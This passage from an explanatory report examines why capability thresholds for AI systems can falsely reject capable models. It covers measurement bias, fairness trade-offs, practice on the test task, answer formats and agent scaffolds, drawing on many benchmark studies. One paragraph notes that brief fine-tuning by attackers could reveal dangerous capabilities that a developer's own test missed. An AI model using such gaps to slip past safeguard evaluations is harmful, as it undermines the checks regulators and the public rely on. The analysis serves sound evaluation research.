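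Without step 5, an evaluator could mistake a difference in ability for bias. Borsboom, Romeijn and Wicherts (2008), in *Measurement Invariance Versus Selection Invariance*, show that two groups of differing ability generally have different error rates even on a perfectly invariant test. In one of their examples, everybody is competent, and people one unit above the competence line fail 16% of the time while people two units above it fail 2% of the time, whatever their group. In the weaker group, 80% of people are one unit above the line and 20% are two units above it. In the stronger group, these proportions are reversed. The false-negative rate is therefore 0.8 × 0.16 + 0.2 × 0.02, or about 13%, in the weaker group and 5% in the stronger. Similarly, if the competent systems of a new build only just meet the standard, they will fail more often than the reference family's competent systems,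 even without any score shift.

Lai and colleagues apply the method to four questions about positive feelings from a depression questionnaire, one of which has a different baseline for Chinese and Dutch older people. If all four questions worked the same way in both groups, a single cut score would identify 61% of the Dutch people who truly lack positive feelings, but with the biased question it identifies 46%. They use this example to illustrate the method, not to judge the questionnaire. In another example, with invented numbers, three of the four questions are biased but the biases nearly cancel, so sensitivity in the disadvantaged group falls only from 63.8% to 62.7%.

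In real data, too, the number of biased questions is a poor guide to the harm. Black, Humphrey and colleagues (2023), in *Mental Health and Well-being Measures for Mean Comparison and Screening in Adolescents*, applied the method to the answers of 37,149 pupils aged 12 to 15. For each of five questionnaires, they set a cut score that would select the quarter of pupils with the worst results. The table shows three of the five.

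| Questionnaire | Items with different baselines for girls and boys | Sensitivity for girls | Sensitivity for boys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional difficulties | 10 of 10 | 94% | 51% |
| Positive feelings | 5 of 5 | 93% | 72% |
| Mental well-being | 6 of 7 | 82% | 79% |

A school that used the emotional difficulties scale to decide whom to help would miss 6% of the girls and 49% of the boys who need help. The published rates imply that about a quarter of each sex truly belonged in the worst-off group, but the cut score selected 37% of girls and only 13% of boys. Differences in need can therefore explain little of the gap in missed cases. Nearly all the items on the well-being scale were biased too, but a single cut score worked about equally well for both sexes. The study did not compare the results with a clinician's diagnosis, so "need" here means a high level of the trait that the statistical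 model estimates.

If places are limited, a biased test also gives the favoured group the places that the other group loses. Lai and Zhang (2021), in *Classification Accuracy of Multidimensional Tests*, imagine a manager who selects the top 10% of job applicants from two equally able groups combined. With biased questions, the manager selects 13.4% of one group and 6.7% of the other. A buyer who shortlists the top tenth of AI systems could make the same mistake, and couldn't correct it by lowering a pass mark because the number of places is fixed.

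### Equal error rates

It seems fair that competent systems should fail equally often whatever their build. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, call this standard equal opportunity. For builds A and B, it requires

P(pass | competent, A) = P(pass | competent, B)

which also makes the false-negative rates equal. Their stricter standard, equalized odds, adds that incompetent systems of both builds must pass equally often.

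The 70% pass mark violates equal opportunity, because the reference system passes 95% of the time and the shifted system 38%. Hardt and colleagues show that a decision-maker can restore equal opportunity by using a different threshold for each group. A pass mark of 63.7% for the shifted system would equalize the pass rates, but the buyer would need to know the size of the shift to calculate it.

Buyers may care more about a test's positive predictive value, which is the share of passing systems that are competent. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gives an equation that links it to the error rates:

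FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

FPR is the false-positive rate, FNR the false-negative rate and PPV the positive predictive value. The base rate, p, is the share of the group that is competent. If two groups have different base rates, an imperfect test generally can't give them the same FPR, FNR and PPV.

For example, an evaluator might test 1,000 systems from each of two families. Half of the systems from family A are competent, compared with one fifth of those from family B. In both families, the test fails 5% of the competent systems and passes 5% of the incompetent ones.

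| | Family A | Family B |
|---|---|---|
| Competent systems that pass | 475 of 500 | 190 of 200 |
| Incompetent systems that pass | 25 of 500 | 40 of 800 |
| Share of passing systems that are competent | 95% | 83% |

The error rates are the same for both families, but a pass from family B is less trustworthy. To ensure that 95% of the family B systems that pass are competent, without failing more of the competent ones, the evaluator would have to cut family B's false-positive rate from 5% to 1.25%, and the error rates would no longer match.

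Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, prove a similar result for scores that estimate a probability. Their three fairness conditions are that a score of, for example, 80% means an 80% chance in both groups, that people who have the property get the same average score in both groups, and that people who lack it do too. All three can hold only if prediction is perfect or the base rates are equal. If they hold approximately, prediction must be nearly perfect or the base rates nearly equal.

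Both papers respond to a dispute about COMPAS, a tool that scores criminal defendants' risk of reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica found that COMPAS wrongly rated black defendants as high risk much more often than white defendants. Its developer replied that a high-risk rating was equally accurate for both groups. Chouldechova shows that these findings are compatible. In the data, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended, so a tool whose high-risk ratings were equally accurate for both groups had to have unequal error rates.

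The same conflict arises if the capability in the table is dangerous and reaching the threshold triggers safeguards. Of the systems released without safeguards, 25 of 500 (5%) in family A are dangerous, compared with 10 of 770 (1.3%) in family B. A regulator who equalised the error rates would still leave the public more exposed to dangerous systems without safeguards from family A than from family B.

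Unequal base rates force a choice between fairness standards, even when a test treats every build alike. But they don't lower any system's score, so they don't justify a score shift. In the 70% example, the two systems had the same ability, and the build caused the whole gap between 5% and 62%.

### What researchers have measured

No published study appears to have measured how often a threshold falsely rejects capable AI systems that are built differently. The 62% above comes from a formula and an assumed shift, and the sensitivities by group come from questionnaires given to people.

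The closest study, *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026), audited HarmBench, a benchmark that tests whether language models refuse harmful requests. It compared 21 OpenAI models with 11 Anthropic models, matching them on their overall tendency to refuse. On 13 of the 398 questions, matched models from the two developers still passed at different rates. Even if all 13 favoured the same developer as strongly as possible, they would change the total score by only 3.3 points.

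Stewart and colleagues then matched the models separately on direct requests, requests inside a longer scenario and requests for copyrighted text. Only one question still showed a difference. The original 13 may therefore have appeared because one score combined different behaviours. But matching on a narrower score can also hide a real difference between developers, so Stewart and colleagues don't rule one out. When they compared closed models with open-weight ones, they found no questions that showed a difference, although the closed models averaged 0.776 and the open ones 0.507. The audit looked at individual questions and set no threshold, so it gives no false-rejection rate.

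To measure one, an evaluator would need a group of systems of the same build that are already known to be competent, as in the contrasting-groups method. Pollanen points out that leaderboard scores alone can't supply the error rates, because they don't show which models are truly good. The group also has to be fairly large. If N competent systems take the test and all of them pass, the evaluator can be 95% confident that the false-rejection rate is below

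1 − 0.05^(1/N)

Showing that the false-rejection rate is below 10% takes 29 systems with no failures, and showing that it is below 5% takes 59. Checkpoints saved during one training run don't automatically count as separate systems, because they resemble one another. Even if all 21 OpenAI models in the HarmBench audit were competent and independent, and all of them passed, the result would only show that the rate is below about 13%.

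## How answer format and practice on the task shift scores

The failure rates calculated so far depend on the size of the score shift, which the examples assumed. Two common causes of a shift are how much a model has practised the type of task in the test and the test's required answer format. Researchers have measured the shifts from both, and they are often larger than the six points in the 70% example.

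### Practice without seeing the test

A language model learns mostly by predicting the next piece of text in web pages, books and code. Little of that text consists of multiple-choice questions answered with a single letter. If a developer adds thousands of such questions from other exams to the training data, the model will get better at multiple-choice tests, even if it never sees a question from the test used to evaluate it.

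Suppose two models each know the answers to 60% of the questions on a four-option test. One has practised and always turns an answer it knows into the right letter. The other manages this only half the time and otherwise picks a letter at random. If a model knows a share θ of the answers and can turn a share k of those into the right letter, its expected score is

kθ + (1 − kθ)/4

The practised model scores 70% and the unpractised one 47.5%. If k is zero, a model scores 25% however much it knows.

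Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, call this kind of practice "training on the test task". They distinguish it from leakage, where the test questions themselves end up in the training data, and don't regard it as cheating. Developers may do it deliberately, by adding question-and-answer data, or indirectly, by choosing the training data that gives the best benchmark results.

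They tested 56 base models, which had been through only their initial training, on MMLU and on GSM8K, a set of maths word problems. The models ranged from 70 million to 70 billion parameters. Models that use more computation in training generally score higher, so the comparison had to allow for that. With the letters slightly changed, they fitted this equation:

accuracy = r + α · max(0, log C − c) + δN

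C is the computation used in training, r is the score from guessing, and c is the point at which models start to beat guessing. N is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for older ones, so δ is the newer models' advantage at equal computation. Around that date, developers began to mention practices such as adding instruction data to the initial training in their technical reports. Moving the cutoff by two months either way did not change the findings.

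The newer models led by about 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues then fine-tuned every model on the same practice data, about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and 600,000 maths problems for GSM8K. After this practice, the gap was no longer significant on either benchmark. The older models had improved far more, and some now scored well above chance.

On the earlier test of 200 questions with a pass mark of 70%, a 7-point drop in score would make a system as capable as the reference fail about 73% of the time.

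The fine-tuning probably did not raise the older models' MMLU scores by teaching them things the newer ones already knew. As Wang and Heckel (2026) point out in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, the practice questions are largely reading comprehension, while MMLU tests general knowledge. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also changed the question format. ARC and HellaSwag, tests of school science and common sense, normally use a *cloze* format, in which the model is shown only the question and its answer is the option whose text it assigns the highest probability. The newer models had no significant lead in that format. When the same questions came with lettered options, the newer models led by roughly as much as they had on MMLU. Their lead on MMLU disappeared when that test was put into cloze format.

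The case is weaker for GSM8K. The older models caught up after practising on 600,000 maths problems, but that much practice could well have taught them some maths, so the result doesn't show that they had the ability all along.

A threshold drawn from one model family can be very misleading when other families have had more or less practice on the task. All the Pythia models, whose training text probably contained little exam-style material, scored no better than guessing, while the Qwen 1.5 models, whose training included instruction data, looked clearly superior. After the same fine-tuning, both families improved at about the same rate as compute increased. Across all 56 models, fine-tuning changed a model's GSM8K ranking by 7.7 places on average, and by 21 in one case.

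Giving older and newer models equal practice did not close every gap between them. The newer models' lead shrank by only 19% on MMLU Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and by 33% on the hardest questions of the mathematics benchmark MATH. MMLU Pro has ten options per question, while most of the practice questions had four. Removing six wrong options from each MMLU Pro question, which left four, cut the remaining lead from 2.4 points to 1.6, and it was no longer significant. The practice may therefore have been too unlike the test, but some of the remaining lead could also be real.

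### Train-before-test

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues doubt that anyone can reliably detect or forbid this kind of practice, so they recommend giving every model the same practice before the test. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) applied this idea to 61 models and 24 benchmarks in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*.

1. Take a set of training questions, at least 1,000 of them, that is separate from the test.
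2. Fine-tune every model on these questions for five passes, trying three learning rates.
3. For each model, keep the version that does best on a third set of questions, held back for this purpose.
4. Score that version on the test.

An evaluator who fine-tunes a new system on the task before testing it against a threshold has to fine-tune the reference system too, then recalculate the threshold from the reference system's new score. Otherwise, the comparison may favor the new system instead of the reference system.

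Zhang and colleagues had no independent measure of ability, so they checked whether different benchmarks ranked the models in the same order. They used Kendall's τ, the share of model pairs that two benchmarks put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The average τ rose from 0.52 to 0.76, so, ignoring ties, two benchmarks agreed on an average of about 88% of model pairs instead of 76%. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 benchmark pairs.

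Zhang and colleagues measured how well each base model, before any fine-tuning, predicted ordinary text written in 2025, after the models' release. This test uses no exam questions, but its rankings matched the benchmark rankings after fine-tuning well, with an average τ of 0.78. That counts against the possibility that the benchmarks agree with one another but are all wrong, for example because their rankings mainly reflect how well each model responds to fine-tuning. The match was much weaker (0.51) for models that developers had already tuned to follow instructions.

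The study also left out six benchmarks on which fine-tuning gave odd results, for instance by failing to improve more than a fifth of the models. The rise in agreement therefore applies to tests where fine-tuning works. A ranking only puts models in order, so more consistent rankings don't show that a threshold is in the right place.

Fine-tuning every model costs much more than testing it, and many recent benchmarks come with no training questions. Some commercial providers also don't make it easy to fine-tune their models, so an outside evaluator could be left with only the unadjusted score.

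### Reinforcement learning on the test questions

Wang and Heckel fine-tuned a small maths model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, separately on 1,000 examples from each of four public collections of worked reasoning. Its accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, varied by more than 16 points depending on the collection. The evaluator's choice of practice data could therefore decide whether a model passes a capability threshold. Some popular tests, such as the AIME mathematics competition, have no official practice set, so the evaluator has to choose one.

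Their alternative needs only one question with a known answer. It uses reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely.

1. Pick one question with a known answer. The model answers it 32 times, and training rewards the correct answers. Repeating this teaches the model what an answer should look like.
2. Take the test questions without their answers. The model answers each one 32 times, and training rewards whichever answers match the most common one.
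3. Score the model on the test.

On MATH500, the choice of the single question changed the result by less than one point. Because the second step uses the test questions, Wang and Heckel checked for overfitting by training on half of MATH500 and testing on the other half. The scores on the two halves were nearly the same.

Both steps are necessary, at least for some tests. Without the first step, the general-purpose model Qwen2.5-1.5B learned to diagnose appendicitis in 99.93% of its responses on a clinical test. A model that always gives the same answer always agrees with the majority, so it earns the reward every time.

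They then compared base models with versions that other researchers had fine-tuned for mathematical reasoning. In published scores, the fine-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B led the base model by an average of 27 points, but this lead almost disappeared after the procedure. A small Llama model rose from 0.6% to 40.5% on MATH500, while a fine-tuned version fell from 50.0% to 46.3%. Versions distilled from DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model, kept a consistent lead, so the procedure doesn't make all models score the same.

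Some of the change in scores may come from differences in setup, because many of the scores from before the procedure come from other papers, while Wang and Heckel produced the later ones themselves, with answers capped at 3,072 tokens. Rewarding the majority answer can also make a model more consistent. If a model gets a problem right on 12 of 32 attempts and gives each wrong answer less often than that, training will push it towards being right every time. That is a real improvement, but someone who runs the original model once per problem won't get it.

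The clinical test most closely resembles a real pass/fail decision. A model must diagnose a patient from their history, examination findings, laboratory results and imaging reports. MedGemma-3-4B, a small medical model, scored 69.4% before practice and 86% afterwards, so a hospital with a pass mark of 80% would have accepted it only after the practice. Two small Qwen3 models reached about the level of the doctors in an earlier study.

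The procedure is also faster than ordinary fine-tuning. In a trial with one very small model on GSM8K, direct testing took 19 minutes, the reinforcement learning version took 6.6 times as long, and fine-tuning took 32 times as long. But the procedure doesn't suit tasks such as writing code, because two correct programs may look so different that a majority vote means little. It therefore can't be used for many tests of cybersecurity skill, which matter at safeguard gates.

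### Letters, options and free answers

Some models have long had difficulty with lettered options. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023) reports that Chinchilla 7B, an early Google DeepMind model, beat guessing on MMLU only when the researchers scored it on the text of the answers instead of the letters. They also tested whether models could pick the option that contained a given token, which requires no knowledge of a subject. The 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla beat chance on this task, but the 7-billion-parameter one did not.

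*An Empirical Study of Mamba-based Language Models* (Waleffe, Byeon and colleagues, 2024) provides the clearest comparison of differently built models. Most language models are Transformers, which can use every earlier token when generating the next one. Mamba models instead compress earlier tokens into a fixed-size memory, which makes them faster on long texts. Waleffe and colleagues trained a Transformer and two Mamba models of about 8 billion parameters on the same 1.1 trillion tokens, then tested them on MMLU in three formats, with five worked examples each time.

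| Model | Options shown, answer is a letter | Options shown, answer is the text | Cloze: no options shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 46.3% | 46.6% | 39.2% |
| Mamba | 28.0% | 29.2% | 39.3% |
| Mamba-2 | 29.2% | 30.7% | 38.2% |

If an evaluator had set a pass mark of 40% based on the Transformer's score when answering with letters, both Mamba models would have failed by more than 10 points, even though they did about as well as the Transformer in cloze format. Scoring the text of the answer barely helped them, so their difficulty was in using the list of options, and more lenient scoring would not have fixed it. The cloze format isn't neutral either, because the Transformer scored 7 points higher with the options shown than without them.

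Bick, Xing and Gu (2025), in *Understanding the Skill Gap in Recurrent Language Models*, traced the skill of picking the letter of a multiple-choice answer to a few small components, called heads, that move information between parts of the text. They cut Llama-3.1-8B, a Transformer, to about half its size, and it still scored 66% on MMLU. Disabling a single head then removed nearly all of its success with letters but had almost no effect on what it knew. Its MMLU score fell to about 25%, the level of guessing, while its average on six other tests, which score the text of the answer, stayed at 39%.

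The gap between the architectures mostly closed with more training. After 3.5 trillion tokens, Mamba-2 trailed the Transformer by 1.4 points on the standard test. A hybrid that was mostly Mamba-2 with a few Transformer-style layers beat the Transformer by 3.5 points. So the problem affects models early in training, or with unusual designs, far more than mature ones.

Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, asked whether extra task demands lower weaker models' scores more than stronger models' scores. The idea comes from child psychology, where a young child may fail a test because the question is confusing or there is too much to remember. They tested four abilities in 13 open models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, using a more demanding and a less demanding method for each ability.

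For number puzzles and trick questions, the more demanding test required the model to write the answer, and the less demanding one compared the probabilities it gave to a few possible answers. This comparison involves no letters, so it avoids the problem that the Mamba models had. For word prediction and grammar, the comparison was between asking the model and reading its probabilities, as in the earlier example of subject-verb agreement.

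The gap between the two methods was generally wider for smaller models. This pattern was statistically significant for number puzzles, word prediction and grammar, but not for trick questions, and the Pythia models mostly didn't show it. Hu and Frank also tested ten checkpoints from the training of one model, OLMo 7B, on the puzzles and word prediction, and in both cases the less demanding method revealed the ability earlier in training. They used only one wording for each question about language, so a different wording could change the size of the gap.

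If the pattern holds more widely, a threshold set with a large model will disadvantage small models most. A small specialist model might know as much about its subject as the large reference model and still lose more points because of the question format.

### Current models

Most of the models in those experiments are now several generations old, but more recent studies show that format still matters.

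*LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) tracked when facts became usable in different formats during training. The model could use them to complete sentences after about 70,000 training steps, to answer open questions after 85,000, and to answer multiple-choice questions after 99,000. A negated form of multiple choice took 868,000. An evaluator who tested the model partway through training could therefore have concluded that it did or didn't know a fact, depending on the format.

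Among the strongest models, format affects scores most clearly through the way programs read answers. *The IOL-AI Challenge* (2026) scored frontier models on International Linguistics Olympiad problems with a program that matched answers to the key by position, so one missing line could cause a whole row of correct answers to be marked wrong. Light cleanup, such as removing item labels copied into the answers, raised Claude Opus from 61.0 to 75.1 and GLM-5.2 from 30.5 to 45.0. Models whose answers were already clean gained nothing. A pass mark of 70 set with one of those models would have rejected Claude Opus because of how it formatted its answers.

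Other results are harder to interpret. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) removed the answer options from GPQA-Diamond, a set of very difficult science questions, and had a panel of language models grade the free-form answers. Average accuracy across 11 models fell from 66% to 51%, and the best model's fell from 91% to 77%. But removing the options also makes the questions harder, because a model can no longer guess among them or eliminate wrong ones. And if every model's accuracy fell equally, the change in format would not put any build at a disadvantage.

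*Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) gave six commercial chatbots the same 150 questions about the news with and without answer options, and the rankings were identical. This is good evidence that format matters less for choosing the best of several current models, but weaker evidence about thresholds, because a model can keep its rank and still drop below a fixed line. The drops also varied in size. GPT-5's was about 15%, similar to those of the other models that were good at finding news, but not to GPT-4o-mini's.

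Verdicts on individual cases are less stable. *ClinEdge* (2026) gave seven models six medical cases both with and without answer options, keeping the patient, image and clinical question the same. The format changed 16 of the 42 pass-or-fail verdicts (38%). Ten went from a fail with options to a pass without them, and six went the other way. Six of the ten came from one case, a worn cervical spine, which one model passed with options and all seven passed without. With so few cases the 38% is imprecise, and some verdicts might also change if a model answered the same question twice. Still, a buyer couldn't correct for the format by adding a fixed number of points to every multiple-choice score, because neither format was consistently easier.

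### When learning a format quickly matters

A sceptic could reply that a model which needs 100,000 practice questions to handle lettered answer options is a worse model. Adapting quickly to an unfamiliar task is one of the most useful things a general-purpose system can do, and the score no longer measures it when every model gets the same fine-tuning.

Bick and colleagues found that the heads that pick out the letter of a multiple-choice answer also matter for maths problems, multi-step reasoning and understanding dialogue, which all require finding information earlier in a text. The Mamba models of Waleffe and colleagues also failed to look up a number in a phone book once the text passed about 500 tokens, and Mamba-2 still failed after the longer training that nearly closed its gap on MMLU. A hospital that wants a system to find a drug dose in a long patient record should worry about this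 weakness, but it should test for it with long records. A low score on a multiple-choice knowledge test doesn't show whether the model lacks medical knowledge or can't look things up, and Mamba-2's later MMLU score would have hidden its lookup problem almost entirely.

Whether quick adaptation should count depends on what will happen to the model after the decision. Zhang and colleagues recommend direct testing to judge whether a model is ready to use as it is, and train-before-test to judge what it could do after adaptation. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compare practice on the test task to the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, where runners who had trained at altitude were better prepared for the thin air. A coach should have preferred those runners for Mexico City but given their advantage less weight for a race at sea level.

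A buyer who will use a model unchanged should test it unchanged, in the format the job requires. If the job has no fixed format, a threshold test that accepts several formats will remove some of the score shift caused by format. A buyer who plans to fine-tune the model should compare the candidates after fine-tuning, with about as much practice data as the buyer has. For a buyer with only 50 labelled examples, a model that learns the task from 50 is better than one that needs 100,000, even if the two would perform equally well with enough data.

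A model's slow adaptation to a task offers little protection at a safeguard gate once attackers can fine-tune the model, as they can when the developer publishes its weights. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that models normally began to beat guessing on MMLU at about 10²² training operations. After fine-tuning on 64,000 practice examples, models did so at about 6 × 10²⁰, roughly a seventeenth as much computation. If the same holds for tests of dangerous knowledge, a model could score no better than guessing when the developer tests it and well above that after an attacker briefly fine-tunes it.

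## How scaffolds and inference budgets shift scores

Most of the tests described so far give a model one question at a time. Many newer tests give an agent a whole job, such as repairing a program or updating a company's records, and score the result. An agent is a model running inside a scaffold (often called a harness), and evaluators usually cap the tokens, time or steps it may use. The scaffold and the cap are separate from a system's build, but either can lower one build's score far more than another's.

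### What a scaffold does to a score

The scaffold and the model take turns. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Fail*, describe the loop formally. In outline, it works like this:

1. The scaffold sends the model its instructions, a list of tools and a record of the work so far.
2. The model replies, usually with a request to use a tool.
3. The scaffold parses the reply. If it can read the request, it runs the tool and adds the result to the record. Otherwise it returns an error, tries again or gives up.
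4. When the record gets too long, the scaffold summarises or deletes parts of it.
5. When a stopping rule applies, the scaffold ends the run and hands the work to the scoring program.

A model can lose points at any of these steps. *Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) inspected 261 runs of Qwen3.8-27B, a fairly small open model, in a scaffold called Goose. The model called nonexistent tools 69 times, and 68 of those calls were for a tool that reads files. Goose has no such tool, so a model has to read text files through the command line, which other models worked out. Qwen averaged 25.9 points out of 100 with Goose and 65.1 with OpenCode, a scaffold that does have the tool. The missing tool came up on only 33 tasks, so it can't explain the whole gap. On some other tasks, Qwen made the key decisions but kept reconsidering details and never wrote a plan.

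In 38 of 237 runs of DeepSeek-V4-Flash with the scaffold Nanobot, the scaffold's memory handling replaced tool results with a notice before they reached the model.

A scaffold can also handle so many of a task's steps that the score hardly depends on the model. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (Zhang, Motaali and colleagues, 2026) audited a data-extraction test whose scaffold automatically retried failed requests, removed duplicates and submitted the results. On one task, seven models submitted identical data and all got full marks. When the models had to do these steps themselves, their scores ranged from 0 to 1. A qualification gate that used the original scaffold would accept almost any model.

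### Models trained with one scaffold

Developers now train many models as agents by rewarding them for completing tasks inside a scaffold. The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026), on a coding model, warns that a model trained with only one scaffold may learn that scaffold's conventions along with the task. It may learn one format for requesting tools and make more requests that another scaffold can't parse. It may rely on seeing its past steps in a particular order. It may also depend on the scaffold's prompts to reflect or stop, and plan badly without them.

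*CoTrace* (2026) compares three versions of one model on SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software bugs. With a simple third-party scaffold, the version trained on worked examples fixed 24.7% of the bugs, while the other two fixed 34.7% and 36.7%. With a scaffold that its developers had adapted during training, the same version fixed 35.0%, and runs that ended without a repair to submit fell from 155 to 64. The adapted scaffolds also helped the other two versions, so part of the gain may come from better scaffolds in general. Still, a pass mark of 30% would have rejected this version with the simple scaffold and admitted it with the adapted one.

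Some of what a model learns in one scaffold carries over to others, though. *OpenForgeRL* (2026) trained a model with one scaffold and tested it in two unfamiliar ones, where it beat the untrained model by 3.3 and 4.6 points. Training with all three scaffolds raised these gains to 9.5 and 20.3 points. Some developers now train with several scaffolds, and *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes using many small ones built from interchangeable parts. A newcomer trained this way will probably lose little in an unfamiliar scaffold, but one trained with a single scaffold could lose a lot, especially if the reference system's developer also built the test's scaffold.

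### Ten models in seven scaffolds

Yao and colleagues ran the broadest experiment. They tested each of ten models in all seven scaffolds on 274 tasks based on everyday office and software work. A program checked the finished files and gave partial credit. Each scaffold kept its own prompts, tools and memory handling, and every run was limited to 150 turns. The table shows average scores for four of the models in three of the scaffolds.

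| Model | Claude Code | OpenCode | Goose |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 71.6 | 71.0 | 71.5 |
| GLM-5.3 | 68.7 | 70.3 | 68.0 |
| Kimi-K3 | 60.0 | 69.5 | 67.0 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 61.7 | 65.1 | 25.9 |

Suppose an evaluator uses GLM-5.3 as the reference system and sets the threshold three points below its score. With Claude Code, the threshold is 65.7 and Kimi-K3 fails by almost six points. With OpenCode, the threshold is 67.3 and Kimi-K3 passes by two points.

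A scaffold that costs every model five points does no harm here, since the threshold falls too. The damage comes from the interaction, which is the part of a pair's score that the model's average and the scaffold's average don't predict:

interaction = pair's score − model's average − scaffold's average + overall average

Calculated from the published scores, the interaction between model and scaffold is about −7 points for Kimi-K3 with Claude Code (60.0 − 66.0 − 65.9 + 65.0) and about −24 for Qwen with Goose.

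Most pairs of model and scaffold score much closer to what the averages predict. Yao and colleagues used some of the tasks to pick the best scaffold for each model, then compared it with a single shared scaffold on other tasks. The average score changed by no more than 0.14 points, but the share of tasks that earned full credit rose by 2.5 to 2.7 points. The choice of scaffold is therefore a problem for a threshold on the average score only in a few badly matched pairs, but it has a larger effect across pairs when the threshold is on the full-credit rate. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest average score, which varied little between scaffolds, but its full-credit rate varied by 9 points. Each model attempted each task only once per scaffold, so differences of a point or two may be due to chance.

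### When models change places

*When Agents Fail* tested four models in each of four scaffolds on four benchmarks, and three of those models in the same scaffolds on two more benchmarks. It repeated every task in these crossed panels four times. With some additional tests, the total came to 52,168 runs.

On 45 software repair tasks, MiniMax M3 scored 30.6 with Codex CLI, OpenAI's scaffold, and 62.8 with OpenCode. DeepSeek V4 Flash Preview scored 36.1 with Codex CLI and 32.2 with OpenCode. A pass mark of 35 would therefore have admitted only DeepSeek with Codex CLI and only MiniMax with OpenCode. DeepSeek's lead with Codex CLI is small for 45 tasks and could be chance, but MiniMax's 32-point gain with OpenCode is far too large to be chance. On LOCA-Bench, which tests planning over long records, Codex CLI was the better of the two scaffolds tried with MiniMax, which scored 87.0 with it and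 12.7 with Pi.

*When Agents Fail* also shows that checking for crashes can miss poor performance. On ClawMark, a set of multi-day office jobs, every run of Kimi K2.7 with Codex CLI ended normally and produced output the scoring program could read, yet the average score was 12. With OpenCode, only 88% of runs ended cleanly, but the average score was 70. In some runs with Codex CLI and Pi, the model planned an action in its reasoning but never issued it. These runs scored about as badly as the rest, however, so most of the 58-point gap remains unexplained.

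The scaffold also affects the scores of strong proprietary models. On SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of software tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% with the benchmark's standard scaffold, SEAL, and 55.4% with Claude Code. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) take these figures from a software vendor's leaderboard in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* and point out that the scores of the six leading models spanned only 4.9 points under SEAL. The two scaffolds differ in many ways, so the comparison doesn't show what produced the extra 9.5 points.

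In their own, more controlled experiment, they ran three models in three scaffolds on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, twice each. Changing the scaffold moved a model's score by 8.5 to 13 points, while changing the model within a scaffold moved it by 2.5 to 5. They compared the order of each pair of models across each pair of scaffolds, and it changed in six of the nine comparisons. But they had chosen closely matched models, and one of the scaffolds was deliberately bare, with no retries or memory management. Some of the reversals also rest on gaps of half a point, which is one success in 200 attempts.

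### Separating the model from the scaffold

Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, estimated how much of the variation in scores belongs to the model. They analysed 29,923 runs on nine benchmarks, covering 54 models and 13 scaffolds, with a method that splits the variance V into parts. The reliability of a model ranking is then

V(model) / [V(model) + V(model × task)/t + V(model × scaffold)/k + V(rest)/(tk)]

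where t is the number of tasks and k the number of scaffolds. V(model) is the variance that persists whatever the task or scaffold. V(model × scaffold) is the variance from models suiting some scaffolds better than others.

Adding tasks shrinks every unwanted term except V(model × scaffold). If that term is as large as V(model), a test with one scaffold can't exceed a reliability of 0.5, even with infinitely many tasks. With four scaffolds, the maximum rises to 0.8.

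The benchmarks ranked fixed pairs of model and scaffold very reliably, with reliability between 0.935 and 0.994. For ranking the models alone, reliability ranged from 0.148 to 0.841, and adding infinitely many tasks would have raised it by at most 0.097. Hardy and colleagues also estimated how closely rankings of the same models would agree under two different scaffolds. Agreement was 0.852 on CORE-Bench Hard but only 0.151 on Online-Mind2Web, a web-browsing test. These estimates are rough because each benchmark had only two or three scaffolds. The 95% interval for Online-Mind2Web runs from 0.004 to 0.577.

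Thresholds are less reliable than rankings. The formula leaves out any scaffold effect that is equal for all models, since it can't change their order. That effect can still push a new system below a threshold if the evaluator took the reference score from a different scaffold. Hardy and colleagues found that scores were substantially less reliable than rankings on every benchmark.

### Three models that kept their order

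In *Beyond Final Scores* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026), the scaffold mattered much less. Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Kimi-K2.7-Code each attempted 36 long research and engineering tasks three times, with Claude Code, with OpenCode and with the scaffold made by the model's own developer (Claude Code, for Opus). The three models finished in the same order every time. Changing the scaffold moved a model's average score by at most 0.055 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the average of its best attempts by at most 0.035.

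This result is compatible with the reversals. Opus led GPT-5.5 by 0.076 under Claude Code, and switching to another scaffold raised GPT-5.5's average by at most 0.019. Interactions of that size can reorder nearly tied models, as in the three-by-three experiment, but not models this far apart. All three scaffolds were also mature products, and Yao and colleagues found that stronger models generally vary less between scaffolds.

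The tasks may have helped too. Agents had 2 to 12 hours, depending on the task, and received a score from a checking program after each attempt, so an agent that had trouble with an unfamiliar tool may have had time to recover. Nobody has tested this explanation, but an experiment could run the same models and scaffolds with and without the feedback.

The stable order is less reassuring for someone setting a threshold, because a model can cross the threshold while staying in third place. Kimi's average rose by 0.055, or 5.5 points on a 100-point scale, when it moved from Claude Code to its own developer's scaffold. That is close to the six-point shift that made a capable system fail 62% of the time in the earlier example.

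### Token, time and step limits

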